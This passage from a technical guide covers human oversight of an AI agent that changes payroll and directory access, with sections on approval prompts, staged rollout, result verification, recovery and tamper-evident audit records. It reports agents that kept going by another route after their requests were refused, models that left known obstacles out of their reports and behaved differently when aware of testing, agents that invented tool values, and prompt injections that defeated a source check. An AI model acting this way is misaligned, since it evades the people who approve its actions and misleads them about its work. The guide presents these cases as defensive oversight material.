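Reviewers may also disagree about which requests are dangerous. Turan had three reviewers label the 125 actions as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa compares the observed agreement P with the agreement Pₑ expected by chance:

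**κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)**

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 means the reviewers agreed about 71% of the time.

The three reviewers were language models instructed to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, which shows how much a model's instructions affect its judgement. Human administrators might agree with each other more or less than these models did.

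### Asking less often

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to have fixed rules block clear violations, so that people review only the cases that need judgement. Hossain and colleagues tested software that tracked where data came from and blocked any action it classified as harmful or could not assess. In 120 attack runs per model, the software reduced the number that ended in a harmful action from 52 to 6 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person instead of blocking them.

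The harness can also combine related changes into one request. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with this file system as without it, and they interrupted the user less. For the payroll, one request that lists five removals is easier to judge than five separate prompts, because the owner can see who will be left.

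Users rejected 39% of whole plans but only 3% of individual prompts, according to figures that Hyrax attributes to Anthropic. This may be because they read plans more carefully, but they could also have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

But fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's study, participants whose requests a model had already screened saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but approved a slightly larger share of the overreaching actions. The session lasted about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

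If a combined request lets the owner only accept or reject the whole list, one mistaken removal may go through with four correct ones. The owner must be able to refuse a single item, and the harness needs a separate approval record for each accepted change.

Past approvals are a poor reason for an agent to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues note that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, not a lasting preference. If Bianchi has approved ten removals in a row, the agent shouldn't conclude that Bianchi wants the eleventh to happen automatically. Yu and colleagues suggest more oversight instead, with a second person checking long runs of approvals and reviewers rotating.

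### Consequences and reversibility

Prompts can also group changes by their consequences instead of by technical command. The payroll removals use three different commands, but the owner needs to know which people lose only payroll access and which also lose something else. Hossain and colleagues' results make this approach promising but don't prove that it works. But a category like "remove access" would be as broad as "delete something" in Yan's study, which covered both necessary and unwanted actions.

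Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A countdown could work for removing someone's eligible role, because an administrator can restore it quickly. It would be a bad choice for the emergency account, since the people who need to restore it may be unable to sign in.

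Granting access can be harder to undo than it looks. An administrator can withdraw the payroll role in seconds, but the person who held it may already have copied everyone's bank details. The approval prompt should therefore state what the person could do or copy before anyone withdraws the access.

### Sending the request to the owner

The administrator who made the request is convenient to ask but isn't independent. M. Rossi, for example, can confirm that the agent understood the instruction, but may not know why a particular clerk needs payroll access. The resource's owner is more likely to know, which is why the university system described by Wessner and colleagues leaves the final decision to owners.

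Some changes have more than one owner. Removing u-2041 from Night Support affects the payroll and the servers that Night Support looks after, so Bianchi's approval alone isn't enough. The harness can find the second owner from the list of other permissions u-2041 would lose.

None of the user studies above compared owners with other reviewers, so the argument for choosing owners is based on what they know. Owners can get tired too, particularly if they are responsible for many systems. They also need a deputy for when they are away or when a request concerns their own access.

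### A poor prompt and a good one

Here is a poor prompt for the payroll removal:

```text
payroll-agent wants to make 5 changes to clean up
unused access. This is routine maintenance.

[Approve]  [Approve and don't ask again]  [Reject]
```

The owner can't tell from the prompt who will lose access. One of the faulty payroll queries also returned five names, so it would have produced the same prompt. The word "routine" is the agent's opinion, and an owner who clicks the second button in a hurry approves every later clean-up too.

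A better prompt might look like this:

```text
REQUEST FROM M. ROSSI, 1 DECEMBER 2026
"Remove everyone who hasn't used their payroll admin
access in the last 90 days."

RESULT
5 people lose payroll admin access. 11 identities keep it,
including the protected emergency account.

LOSE PAYROLL ACCESS ONLY                 LAST PAYROLL USE
1. A. Conti   (u-1187)  direct role      3 June
2. P. Weber   (u-1542)  direct role      19 July
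3. S. Okafor  (u-2960)  eligible role    21 July

D. Marino (item 4, u-2041) and T. Larsen (item 5, u-3377) would also lose access to server restarts and the shift calendar. Both are listed under Night Support, Marino with the date 14 August and Larsen with 30 July. The owner of Night Support must also approve both changes.

EVIDENCE
Payroll admin log, with entries for every week since 1 May.
[Open log]  [Open query]

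NOT KNOWN
Whether any of the five need access for year-end work.

UNDO
An administrator can restore all five. Restoring access
won't make up for work missed in the meantime.

Each change can run once, within 15 minutes of approval.

For each person:
[Approve]  [Keep payroll access]  [Use another method]
```

Ordinary code should fill in everything in the prompt except the quotation from Rossi, using the directory, the log and the proposed change. The prompt adds names to the identifiers because an owner recognises "D. Marino" but not "u-2041". It also lists what the system has no information about, since an owner who sees only the dates might assume somebody has checked for year-end work.

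The last two buttons let Bianchi refuse either the outcome or only the method. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on in another way. If Bianchi simply rejects taking Marino out of Night Support, the agent could propose taking the payroll role away from Finance Systems, which would also end Marino's access. "Keep payroll access" rules out both changes. With "Use another method", Bianchi agrees that Marino should lose payroll access but tells the agent to find a way that leaves the server permissions alone.

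## Trial runs, confirming results and undoing mistakes

The payroll owner can predict most of what will happen when D. Marino leaves Night Support, because the change affects one person and the approval prompt lists the consequences. The effects of a new sign-in rule for a whole company are much harder to predict, and a mistake could lock out thousands of people. Administrators can reduce that risk by testing the rule before enforcing it, or by enforcing it on a few people first.

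### Report-only policies and staged rollout

Microsoft calls Entra's sign-in rules Conditional Access policies. A policy might require a phone code from everyone, or block devices that the company doesn't manage. In report-only mode, Entra works out what a policy would do to each sign-in and records the result, but doesn't enforce the policy.

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent looks for gaps in a company's policies and can create new ones in report-only mode. A company can also require an administrator's review before the agent creates anything. Prakash announced that option in August 2025, along with a public preview of staged rollout. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*, staged rollout is now on by default. It works like this:

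1. The agent takes a report-only policy that covers all users and divides the company's groups into five phases. Small groups that are unlikely to have trouble come first, and larger, riskier ones come last.
2. An administrator edits the groups and the timing, then starts the rollout.
3. The agent copies the policy and applies the copy to the first phase. The original stays in report-only mode for everyone and keeps collecting data.
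4. The administrator moves to the next phase, goes back to the previous one, or applies the policy to everyone.
5. If the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during any phase, the rollout pauses, the copy goes back to report-only mode, and the administrator receives a report on the failed sign-ins.

Microsoft's guide contradicts itself about the third step. In one passage the copy starts switched on, and in another it starts in report-only mode. An administrator should check which mode the copy is in, because a first phase without complaints means little if the policy wasn't blocking anyone.

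The 10% limit catches widespread problems better than concentrated ones. Suppose a phase has 2,000 sign-ins a day and the policy blocks all 40 that come from payroll staff. Only 2% of sign-ins are blocked, so the rollout continues even though nobody can run the payroll.

Neither method reveals a problem with an account that never signs in, such as the payroll database's emergency account. Microsoft therefore advises companies to exclude emergency accounts from these policies. Its newer Identity Risk Reduction Agent, which is in public preview (Microsoft, 2026), excludes these accounts from the policy it recommends for privileged users. That policy also starts in report-only mode.

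### Trying out a removal

A company can imitate report-only mode for the payroll removals. The harness records the five names but leaves their access alone for a week, and anyone who opens the payroll database in that time comes off the removal list. Waiting another week does little harm when the access has already gone unused for 90 days, although a trial this short can miss people who need access only at the end of the year.

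The company could also start with a smaller change by having the agent make the two direct holders, A. Conti and P. Weber, eligible for the role instead of removing it. They could then activate the role when they need it, and each activation would be a sign that full removal would have been a mistake. The owner would have to approve this method because it differs from the original request.

Microsoft has added similar intermediate steps for other objects. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) describes a way to deactivate an application without deleting it. The application can no longer sign anyone in, but it keeps its permissions and settings in case an administrator wants to reactivate it.

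### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

After the commands run, the agent might reply, "All five removals are complete." This reply is weak evidence, because the model may leave out a problem it encountered or may have received false information from its tools.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, are an example of the first problem. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the system card (the safety report OpenAI published with the models), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A newer model's reports are therefore not necessarily more complete than its predecessor's.

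These tests may not show how often models omit obstacles in ordinary use. According to the same system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time.

Even a model that reports all the information it has can be wrong if a tool returns bad data. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu et al., 2026) distinguishes explicit failures, such as a network error, from implicit ones, in which a response has the right structure but corrupted content. Its example of an implicit failure is a negative stock count caused by a delayed inventory update. An outdated list of group members is harder to notice than a negative count because it looks like a current list.

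Their benchmark, ToolMaze, tests agents on tasks with several steps and both kinds of failure. Some silent faults affect only the first call to a tool, so calling it again can expose them. Others affect every call, and the agent needs another source. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses ToolMaze to test a harness that rechecks suspicious results and then warns the model. The paper also tests a fault that lasts for two calls, so that an immediate second check gets corrupted data too.

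The researchers also found a fault in ToolMaze's harness. Models sometimes wrote several tool calls in one reply, and the harness ran only the first but stored the whole reply in the conversation. The model then treated the other calls as if they had run too. If a payroll agent had this fault and wrote all five removals in one reply, it could mistakenly report five removals when the harness had made only one. The researchers fixed the fault by storing each reply only up to its first tool call.

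Other tests cover related errors:

- **Invented values.** *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines agents that state values their tools never returned. Its 1,024 test questions cover eight types of tool failure, six of which give no clear signal that anything went wrong. In one type, the tool reports success but returns no data.
- **False success.** *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes the "silent no-op", in which a tool reports success but changes nothing. It lists this as a condition for future tests, so it gives no failure rate.
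- **Unchecked results.** *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) alters what a tool returns but leaves the source data intact, for example by attaching a sales figure to the wrong shop. The test is whether the agent consults the source and whether doing so changes its answer.

### Comparing the system before and after

Ordinary code should read the system before and after the change, then compare the difference with what the owner approved. For each permission, the code should record who holds it and how, such as directly, through a group or as an eligible role.

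Let B be the set of permissions before the change and A the set afterwards. Let R be the approved removals and G the approved grants. Two sets then describe everything that went wrong:

**Unfinished = (R ∩ A) ∪ (G − A)**

**Unapproved = (B − A − R) ∪ (A − B − G)**

The first formula gives the permissions approved for removal that are still present and the approved grants that are missing. The second gives the permissions that someone lost or gained without approval. If both sets are empty, the result matches the approval.

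Here is part of what the comparison might find after the payroll removals:

| Permission | Before | After | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Conti, direct payroll role | Yes | No | As approved |
| D. Marino, member of Night Support | Yes | No | As approved |
| S. Okafor, eligible payroll role | Yes | Yes | Unfinished |
| R. Silva, direct payroll role | Yes | No | Unapproved |

The directory may have reported success for Okafor without deleting anything. A check that counted only active roles would miss this, because nine people have active payroll access whether or not Okafor is still eligible. Silva's case may have nothing to do with the agent, since another administrator could have removed the role at the same moment. Finding out who made the change requires the directory's log, because the comparison shows only that something changed.

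The second reading can also be wrong. One fault *AgentRobustBench* lists is a tool that returns an old copy of the data, and a reading taken straight after a change may show the previous state. The harness can wait and read again before reporting a failure. If the code that reads the directory ignores nested groups, it will ignore them both times and find no difference. For important changes, the company can also compare the result with the payroll database's own list of administrators.

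The comparison should cover everything the affected people could do, not just their payroll access. Otherwise the harness wouldn't detect it if Marino lost a permission that the approval prompt never mentioned.

Microsoft offers two slower comparisons. Its Entra Backup and Recovery service can produce a difference report, which compares a company's current directory with a backup. Microsoft lists users, groups, applications and sign-in policies among the supported objects, but not role assignments, so the report may miss the change to Conti's role. The service makes backups daily, so a report will also include everyone else's changes since the last backup. The second, Drift Detection, reports daily on differences between intended and actual permissions. According to Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, it flags both excessive and missing access, so it could catch a mistake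 that the difference report missed.

### When only part of a change goes through

The five payroll removals are separate commands, so some can succeed while others fail. The directory might go offline after the third, or the agent's token might expire. The owner of Night Support might approve the change for T. Larsen but not for Marino.

A database can often group several changes into a transaction, which applies either all of them or none. This doesn't work when the changes are in different systems that share no transaction. The harness then has to track which commands succeeded and either finish the rest or reverse the ones that ran.

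A half-finished set of removals is usually safe, because the remaining people simply keep their access a little longer. Changes that combine grants and removals are riskier. One way to remove Marino and Larsen without affecting their other permissions was to give the three active members of Night Support the payroll role directly, then take the role away from Finance Systems. That takes four commands:

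- **If the removal runs but a grant fails**, someone who uses the payroll regularly loses access.
- **If the grants run but the removal fails**, Marino and Larsen keep their access, and the three active members hold the role in two ways. If an administrator later takes one of the three out of Night Support to end their payroll access, that person will still have it.

The harness should therefore run the grants first, confirm them in the directory, and only then run the removal.

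Telling an agent to retry a failed command may not help. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which retrying without finding the cause repeated the same errors. They also note that deleting the failed steps from the agent's conversation does not undo a file change or a request already sent to another system. Another study they cite held external actions in a staging area until a check had passed, which reduced irreversible mistakes.

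### What can be undone

Restoring a permission is easy if the company knows exactly what was there before.

| Mistake | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a role | Assign it again on the same terms | Work missed in the meantime |
| Deleted a user or cloud group | Restore it within 30 days | Work missed in the meantime |
| Changed a sign-in policy | Restore the old settings | The effects of wrongly blocked or allowed sign-ins |
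| Granted access to the wrong person | Withdraw it | Data they read, and changes they made |
| Removed the last administrator | Use the emergency account | A lockout, if that account doesn't work |

The reading taken before the change also shows what to restore if the change has to be undone. If the agent wrongly removes Okafor's eligibility and someone restores it as an active role, Okafor ends up with more access than before. The same could happen if someone restores a temporary role without its end date.

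Deleted accounts are in some ways easier to recover than altered ones. Entra keeps deleted users, cloud groups and applications in a recycle bin for 30 days with all their properties intact. As *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* explains, a wrong setting changes the object in place, so nothing goes into the recycle bin. To restore the earlier settings, the company needs a backup or its own record of them.

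Someone can also permanently delete an object before the 30 days are up. In December 2026, Microsoft announced a preview feature that blocks permanent deletion of critical objects for the first seven days. Backup and Recovery keeps backups for seven days on its standard plan and up to 30 on a premium plan, also in preview. If the agent removes someone's access and they don't notice for two weeks, the standard backups from before the mistake will be gone.

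#### Recovery can cause new mistakes

In a scenario from Microsoft, somebody removes a group's exemption from a sign-in policy, which locks those users out. The IT team runs a difference report on the policies, finds the missing exemption and restores only the affected policy. The users regain access within minutes.

Restoring everything would be more dangerous. Suppose an administrator removed a dismissed employee from a privileged group at 9 a.m., and the agent made its mistake at 10. Restoring all groups from last night's backup would fix the mistake but also give the dismissed employee access again.

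Microsoft warns that a recovery takes effect directly and cannot be undone automatically, and recommends reviewing a difference report first. An administrator can limit the recovery to certain object types or to up to 100 specific objects. According to *Backup Difference Report Recovery Model* (2026), the service cannot restore objects copied from a company's on-premises directory, so an administrator has to repair those at the source.

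Large recoveries can also be slow. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Low-Key Debut for Entra ID Backup and Recovery* (2026) reports that processing 500,000 changes can take up to 30 hours. In the site's March 2026 test of the service, the recovery history showed how many objects were affected but not which ones, so a company would have needed its own comparison to confirm that the right ones had come back.

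#### Mistakes that reversal can't repair

Withdrawing access granted by mistake doesn't undo what the person did with it. Besides copying data, they may have created another account or changed someone's bank details, and those changes stay in place. The company has to examine everything the person did while they had access.

A change can lock out both the administrator and the agent. If the agent acts with M. Rossi's rights and removes the role that lets Rossi manage access, the agent can no longer restore that role. Rossi would need another administrator or the emergency account to do so. The harness can refuse any change that would leave nobody able to reverse it.

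### Reliability over a whole task

An agent that performs each step well can still fail often over a whole task. If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all succeed is pⁿ. For the four commands that rearrange Night Support's access, a 97% success rate per command gives

**0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5%**

So about one attempt in nine would leave the job unfinished or wrong.

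*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) measured this effect in company approval processes. Its benchmark puts each of 300 invented projects through several reviews, such as security, legal and IT. The 1,700 reviews average between five and six per project. A review counted as correct only if the decision, findings, evidence and required actions all met the criteria. The last column shows what the independence formula predicts for a project of average length.

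| Model | Single reviews correct | Whole projects correct | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.98% | 76.92% | about 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.29% | 42.33% | about 35% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.18% | 24.67% | about 18% |

The models did somewhat better on whole projects than the formula predicts, probably because their errors were concentrated in certain projects. Ordinary code given the same rules and facts got all 1,700 reviews right. This suggests that a company shouldn't use a model for checks it can write as code, although it helped the code that the facts were already structured.

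Canale warns against comparing the scores of agents that review proposals, like Canale's, with scores from ITBench, a 2025 benchmark, because the tasks differ so much. ITBench's agents carry out IT operations such as keeping services running and handling security.

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate office software through its screens. The 135 tasks come from hospital administration, such as requesting an insurer's approval for treatment and recording the result in the patient's file. The tasks contain 1,698 subtasks, and a task counted only if the agent completed all of its subtasks. For 1,177 subtasks, code checked the final state of the software, so the result didn't depend on the agent's account.

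Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most full tasks, at 36.3%, and GPT-5.4 completed the most subtasks, at 82.8%. Tasks averaged 12.6 subtasks, so an agent that completed 82.8% of subtasks would finish only about 9% of average-length tasks if its errors were independent. Claude finished four times that share with a subtask score no higher than GPT-5.4's, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain tasks. The agents had particular trouble handling documents and moving data between systems.

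Both models now have stronger successors. After training on 100 other tasks, an open model gained 23 percentage points on unseen tasks and overtook the best commercial agent. The payroll agent's job is easier in one respect, because it sends structured commands and doesn't have to find buttons on a screen.

#### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles access will receive similar requests repeatedly. If it does a task right 95% of the time, its chance of doing it right eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

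Researchers measure this kind of consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks in a test. The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents serve simulated users under a company's policies. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where someone can run eight versions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit access changes, because a correct second attempt doesn't make up for removing the wrong administrator on the first.

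To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

**pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so its pass^2 on that task is 80%.

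Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 66%, while one that always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 95%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the company can find the tasks it fails and do them another way. The first will eventually fail on a task that it has done correctly many times.

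Strong models still have difficulty answering consistently. GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The questions concern finance and similar work, so an access agent might do better or worse.

#### The software around the model

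The harness can matter as much as the model. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (Frigo, Saladino and colleagues, 2026) introduces NetLLMeval, a test with questions about emulated computer networks, such as which devices have several addresses or whether two machines are directly connected. Code works out the correct answers from the running network, so nobody has to mark responses by hand.

The researchers ran 24,000 tests with ten models and four designs of the software around the model. The simplest design gives the model all the network's configuration files at once. Another has the model choose one of five search strategies, and ordinary code then collects the relevant files. The most complex design lets the model plan its own search and checks what it finds. Changing the design raised the accuracy of one fairly small open model from 43% to 88%.

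These agents could only read the network. Frigo and colleagues note that a similar benchmark, NetArena, lets agents make repairs, and they consider the agents' low scores on it a sign that such agents are not ready for live networks. Scores for answering questions are therefore weak evidence of how safely an agent makes changes.

A company can test its own agent the same way. It can set up a copy of its directory, give the agent each common request eight times, and use the before-and-after comparison to check whether each attempt succeeded. The harness has to restore the copy between attempts, or the five dormant administrators will already be gone when the second attempt starts.

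## What an audit record must contain

After the agent takes D. Marino out of Night Support, the directory's log might contain this line:

```text
2026-12-01T10:02:14Z  payroll-agent  remove_group_member  night-support  u-2041  success
```

The line records an account, a command and a time. That is often enough when an administrator makes a change by hand, because the company can ask them about it. Asking a language model weeks later is much less useful. The model has no memory of the event, so it would write a plausible explanation from whatever text came with the question.

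The line also leaves out M. Rossi, who made the request, and the words Rossi used. A delegated token would at least add Rossi's name. Also missing are the query and usage data that made Marino look dormant, the two owners' approvals, and the model version. If Marino complains in January, the company can confirm the removal but can't tell whether it was a mistake.

### A record of one removal

A complete record of Marino's removal might look like this:

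| Field | Entry | Where the harness gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session | 10:02:14 UTC, 1 December 2026; session s-5518 | Its own clock and session list |
| Requester | m.rossi | The sign-in token |
| Request | "Remove everyone who hasn't used their payroll admin access in the last 90 days." | The chat, word for word |
| Agent | payroll-agent, version 4.2, with a hash of its code | The installed software |
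| Model | Exact name and version | The model provider's response |
| Access query | Full text of query q-318 | The query as it ran |
| Data relied on | Directory read at 09:41; payroll log with entries for every week since 1 May; last use by u-2041 on 14 August | The returned rows |
| Proposed change | Remove u-2041 from night-support; u-2041 also loses server restarts and the shift calendar | The tool call and a comparison of effective access |
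| Rule check | Policy version 12; escalate | The rule-checking code |
| Approvals | ap-7731, L. Bianchi, 09:50; ap-7732, owner of Night Support, 09:56; a copy of each prompt | The approval store |
| Execution | The exact command, first attempt | The command as sent |
| Response | Success | The directory |
| Confirmed result | u-2041 no longer in the group at 10:04; no unapproved changes | A second reading of the directory |
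| Previous entry | Hash of the entry before this one | The audit store |

The response and the confirmed result are separate fields because a tool can report success without changing anything. The time of the directory reading matters because access can change between the answer and the removal. The copies of the prompts show what the owners agreed to. If Bianchi's prompt didn't mention server restarts, for example, Bianchi didn't consent to losing them. If several bad queries turn up in one month, the model version helps the company check whether they began with an update.

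In practice the harness would write several linked entries, because the approvals come before the removal and the second reading comes after it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record with eight fields for each action: the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the data the agent used, the versions of the agent's code, and any delegation from another agent. The approval field should carry a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to that specific action, because anyone who can write to the log could type in an approver's name.

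#### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and researchers disagree about whether to store it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, arguing that its form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends that developers record how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

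Rejected plans could be useful in the payroll case. If the agent considered taking the role away from Finance Systems and dropped the idea, a reviewer could learn why it chose a method that made Marino lose other permissions. But the written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced the action. A company that stores it should label it as text from the model and keep it separate from the facts the harness recorded.

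### What existing logs record

Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot products contain many of these fields, including the user, the time, the agent and its version, the model and its version, and the files or other resources Copilot accessed. For each resource, the record can show whether Copilot read, created or modified it, whether a policy blocked the access, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in it. The record identifies the prompt and response by number but doesn't contain their text. The common fields Microsoft lists don't include an approval.

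In its general guide, Microsoft tells companies that they need no extra steps once auditing is on, but for Security Copilot it requires an administrator to opt in first. The ordinary audit log then holds settings changes and basic facts about each interaction. The text of prompts and responses is available only through a separate compliance tool with its own policies. Microsoft keeps audit logs for 180 days by default, so a company that reviews privileged access once a year could lose the records for the first half of the year before its review, unless it has extended the period.

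Companies that build their own agents often use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A trace consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a call to a model. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the type of operation and the provider's name. It also has fields for the model, the conversation, errors and the amount of text processed. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version.

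Prompts, responses and system instructions are optional in both documents, which still have "Development" status. A company that keeps the default settings may therefore have a detailed trace of the payroll request that omits Rossi's sentence. Such traces work well for finding faults and slow operations, which is what developers mainly use them for, but an auditor also needs to know who agreed to a change and on what basis.

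### Why the harness must write the record

Shah and Kathrotia reject having the agent write its own log, the simplest way to get an explanation, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. An attacker may also control some of the text it reads. In one study they cite, a single planted line defeated a simple check of data sources in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness remedied this by matching each result to the tool call that produced it and ignoring any statement about the source inside the result.

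In this design, ordinary code in the harness writes every record to a store that the agent can't modify. The design doesn't protect against a compromised harness, a compromised model server, or an operator who can rewrite the store.

#### Eight places where information moves

Most logs record tool calls, but an agent can go wrong long before it makes one. Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's information among four places: the text the model is currently working with, the full history of the session, a memory that lasts between sessions, and the outside systems the agent acts on. The harness moves information among these in eight ways, and each is a point at which it should write a record:

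| Transfer | What happens | Possible failure in the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Data from a tool enters the prompt | A ticket contains hidden instructions |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | It loads an old list of protected accounts |
| Compaction | The harness replaces a long conversation with a summary | "Leave the emergency account alone" disappears |
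| Memory write | The agent saves a note for later sessions | It saves a false claim from a ticket |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved notes | The claim loses its source and looks like company policy |
| Action | A tool call changes another system | One approval leads to two removals |
| Rollback | The harness returns to an earlier state | The agent reuses an approval |
| Delegation | The agent passes work to another agent | The second agent gets more permissions than it needs |

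Information can fail in transit in three ways: the harness lets in something unchecked, loses part of it in rewriting, or restores it incompletely.

In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, programs that summarised long conversations kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. In another study, saved notes lost the limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. A log of tool calls would show neither loss. It would show that the agent removed the emergency account, but not that a summary written twenty minutes earlier had left out Rossi's instruction to protect it.

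Incomplete restoration is harder to see. Servers that run language models often keep the results of processing earlier text to avoid processing it again. If the harness deletes part of a conversation but the server keeps those results, the deleted text can still influence the model even though it is no longer in the request. In a study of open-weight models, this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the stored results fixed every case. The fault occurs only when a server keeps a session's state after the deletion, so many agents probably aren't exposed to it.

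#### A common format

Shah and Kathrotia use the same six-part record for all eight transfers:

1. The type of transfer, the step, the session, the time, and a hash of the previous record.
2. Who or what acted, the person responsible, the permission or approval in force, and how many times the agent has used that approval.
3. Identifiers and hashes of the information going in, with labels for how trustworthy and how confidential it is.
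4. The same details for the information coming out, with pointers to any full text stored elsewhere.
5. The checks that ran and their results, the user's constraints, and other details specific to the transfer.
6. For actions and rollbacks, identifiers for the saved state of the outside system, the conversation, the memory and the model server.

The third and fourth parts connect the records. If the hash of one transfer's output text matches the hash of another's input text, an auditor can trace the text from a ticket, through a saved note, to a removal in a later session.

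Ordinary code can perform many of the checks, such as comparing the account numbers in a conversation with those in its summary. It can't reliably determine whether a reworded summary preserves the constraint protecting the emergency account, so that check needs a model. But a model that reads untrusted text can itself be manipulated by a prompt injection. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest extracting the user's constraints before any outside data enters the conversation, then checking every later summary against them.

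If the harness merges Rossi's request and a ticket into one summary and labels it with the lower of their trust levels, Rossi's words become untrusted. Summarising the two separately avoids this.

### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia wrote the recording software in Python and tested it on 240 runs of several steps each. Half were normal, and included approved privileged actions, summaries and rollbacks. The other half had planted faults of six kinds, with 20 runs for each:

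- hidden instructions with a false source label
- user constraints lost in compaction
- saved notes that had lost the limits on their use
- approvals reused after a rollback
- rollbacks that left old state on the model server
- second agents that broke the limits on permissions or untrusted data

The researchers compared their records with OpenTelemetry traces and a plain log of tool calls. Recall here is the share of faulty runs each method detected.

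| Records | Recall | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs with the original error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks by code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Checks on the traces raised 28 correct alarms and 42 false ones. Because there was no lasting record of approvals, the checks flagged privileged actions that somebody had approved.

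Shah and Kathrotia then removed parts of the full record to see which mattered for locating the original error. The share of errors located fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between incoming and outgoing information, to 65% without the approval details and the identifiers for saved state, and to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text. So if a company can add only one thing to its logs, the links between each action and the data behind it are a good choice.

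The comparison heavily favours the new design, because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their format was built to catch. OpenTelemetry has no field for how often an agent has used an approval, so it was almost certain to do poorly on reused approvals. The test shows that nobody can detect these faults without the relevant information. It does not measure how common the faults are in real use, and the researchers acknowledge that live agents still need testing.

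The six kinds of fault also don't include a badly written query. If the payroll agent's query leaves out nested groups, the harness will store the query and its results correctly, and none of these checks will raise an alarm. An auditor could find the mistake later by reading the query, but not from a log of the removals alone.

Recording took little time or storage. The median time was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds (millionths of a second) for seven of the eight kinds of transfer, and 81.6 for compaction, because the code had to compare two texts. The average record was 524 bytes. These times cover only the work done by ordinary code, which detected 110 of the 120 faulty runs. Model-based checks raised this to 118, but each requires a model call, and Shah and Kathrotia list their cost and accuracy on real failures as open questions.

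### Making changes to old entries visible

Records are of little use in a dispute if someone can quietly edit them. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function H turns any data into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data that gives it too. Each entry stores a hash calculated from its own record, rᵢ, and the hash of the entry before it:

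**hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)**

Suppose the log has three entries. Someone later edits the first so that Bianchi appears to have approved the removal of u-1187 instead of u-2041. The hashes here are shortened and invented:

| Entry | Record | Stored hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bianchi approves removing u-2041 | a41f | 7c90 |
| 2 | The harness sends the removal | 52be | e013 |
| 3 | The directory confirms it | 0d97 | b658 |

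If someone edits the first entry, an auditor who recalculates its hash gets 7c90, which doesn't match the stored a41f. The editor could replace the stored hash as well, but the second entry's hash is calculated partly from the first, so it would then come to e013 instead of the stored 52be. If the editor replaces that hash too, the third entry's hash no longer matches, so hiding the edit requires replacing the hash in every later entry.

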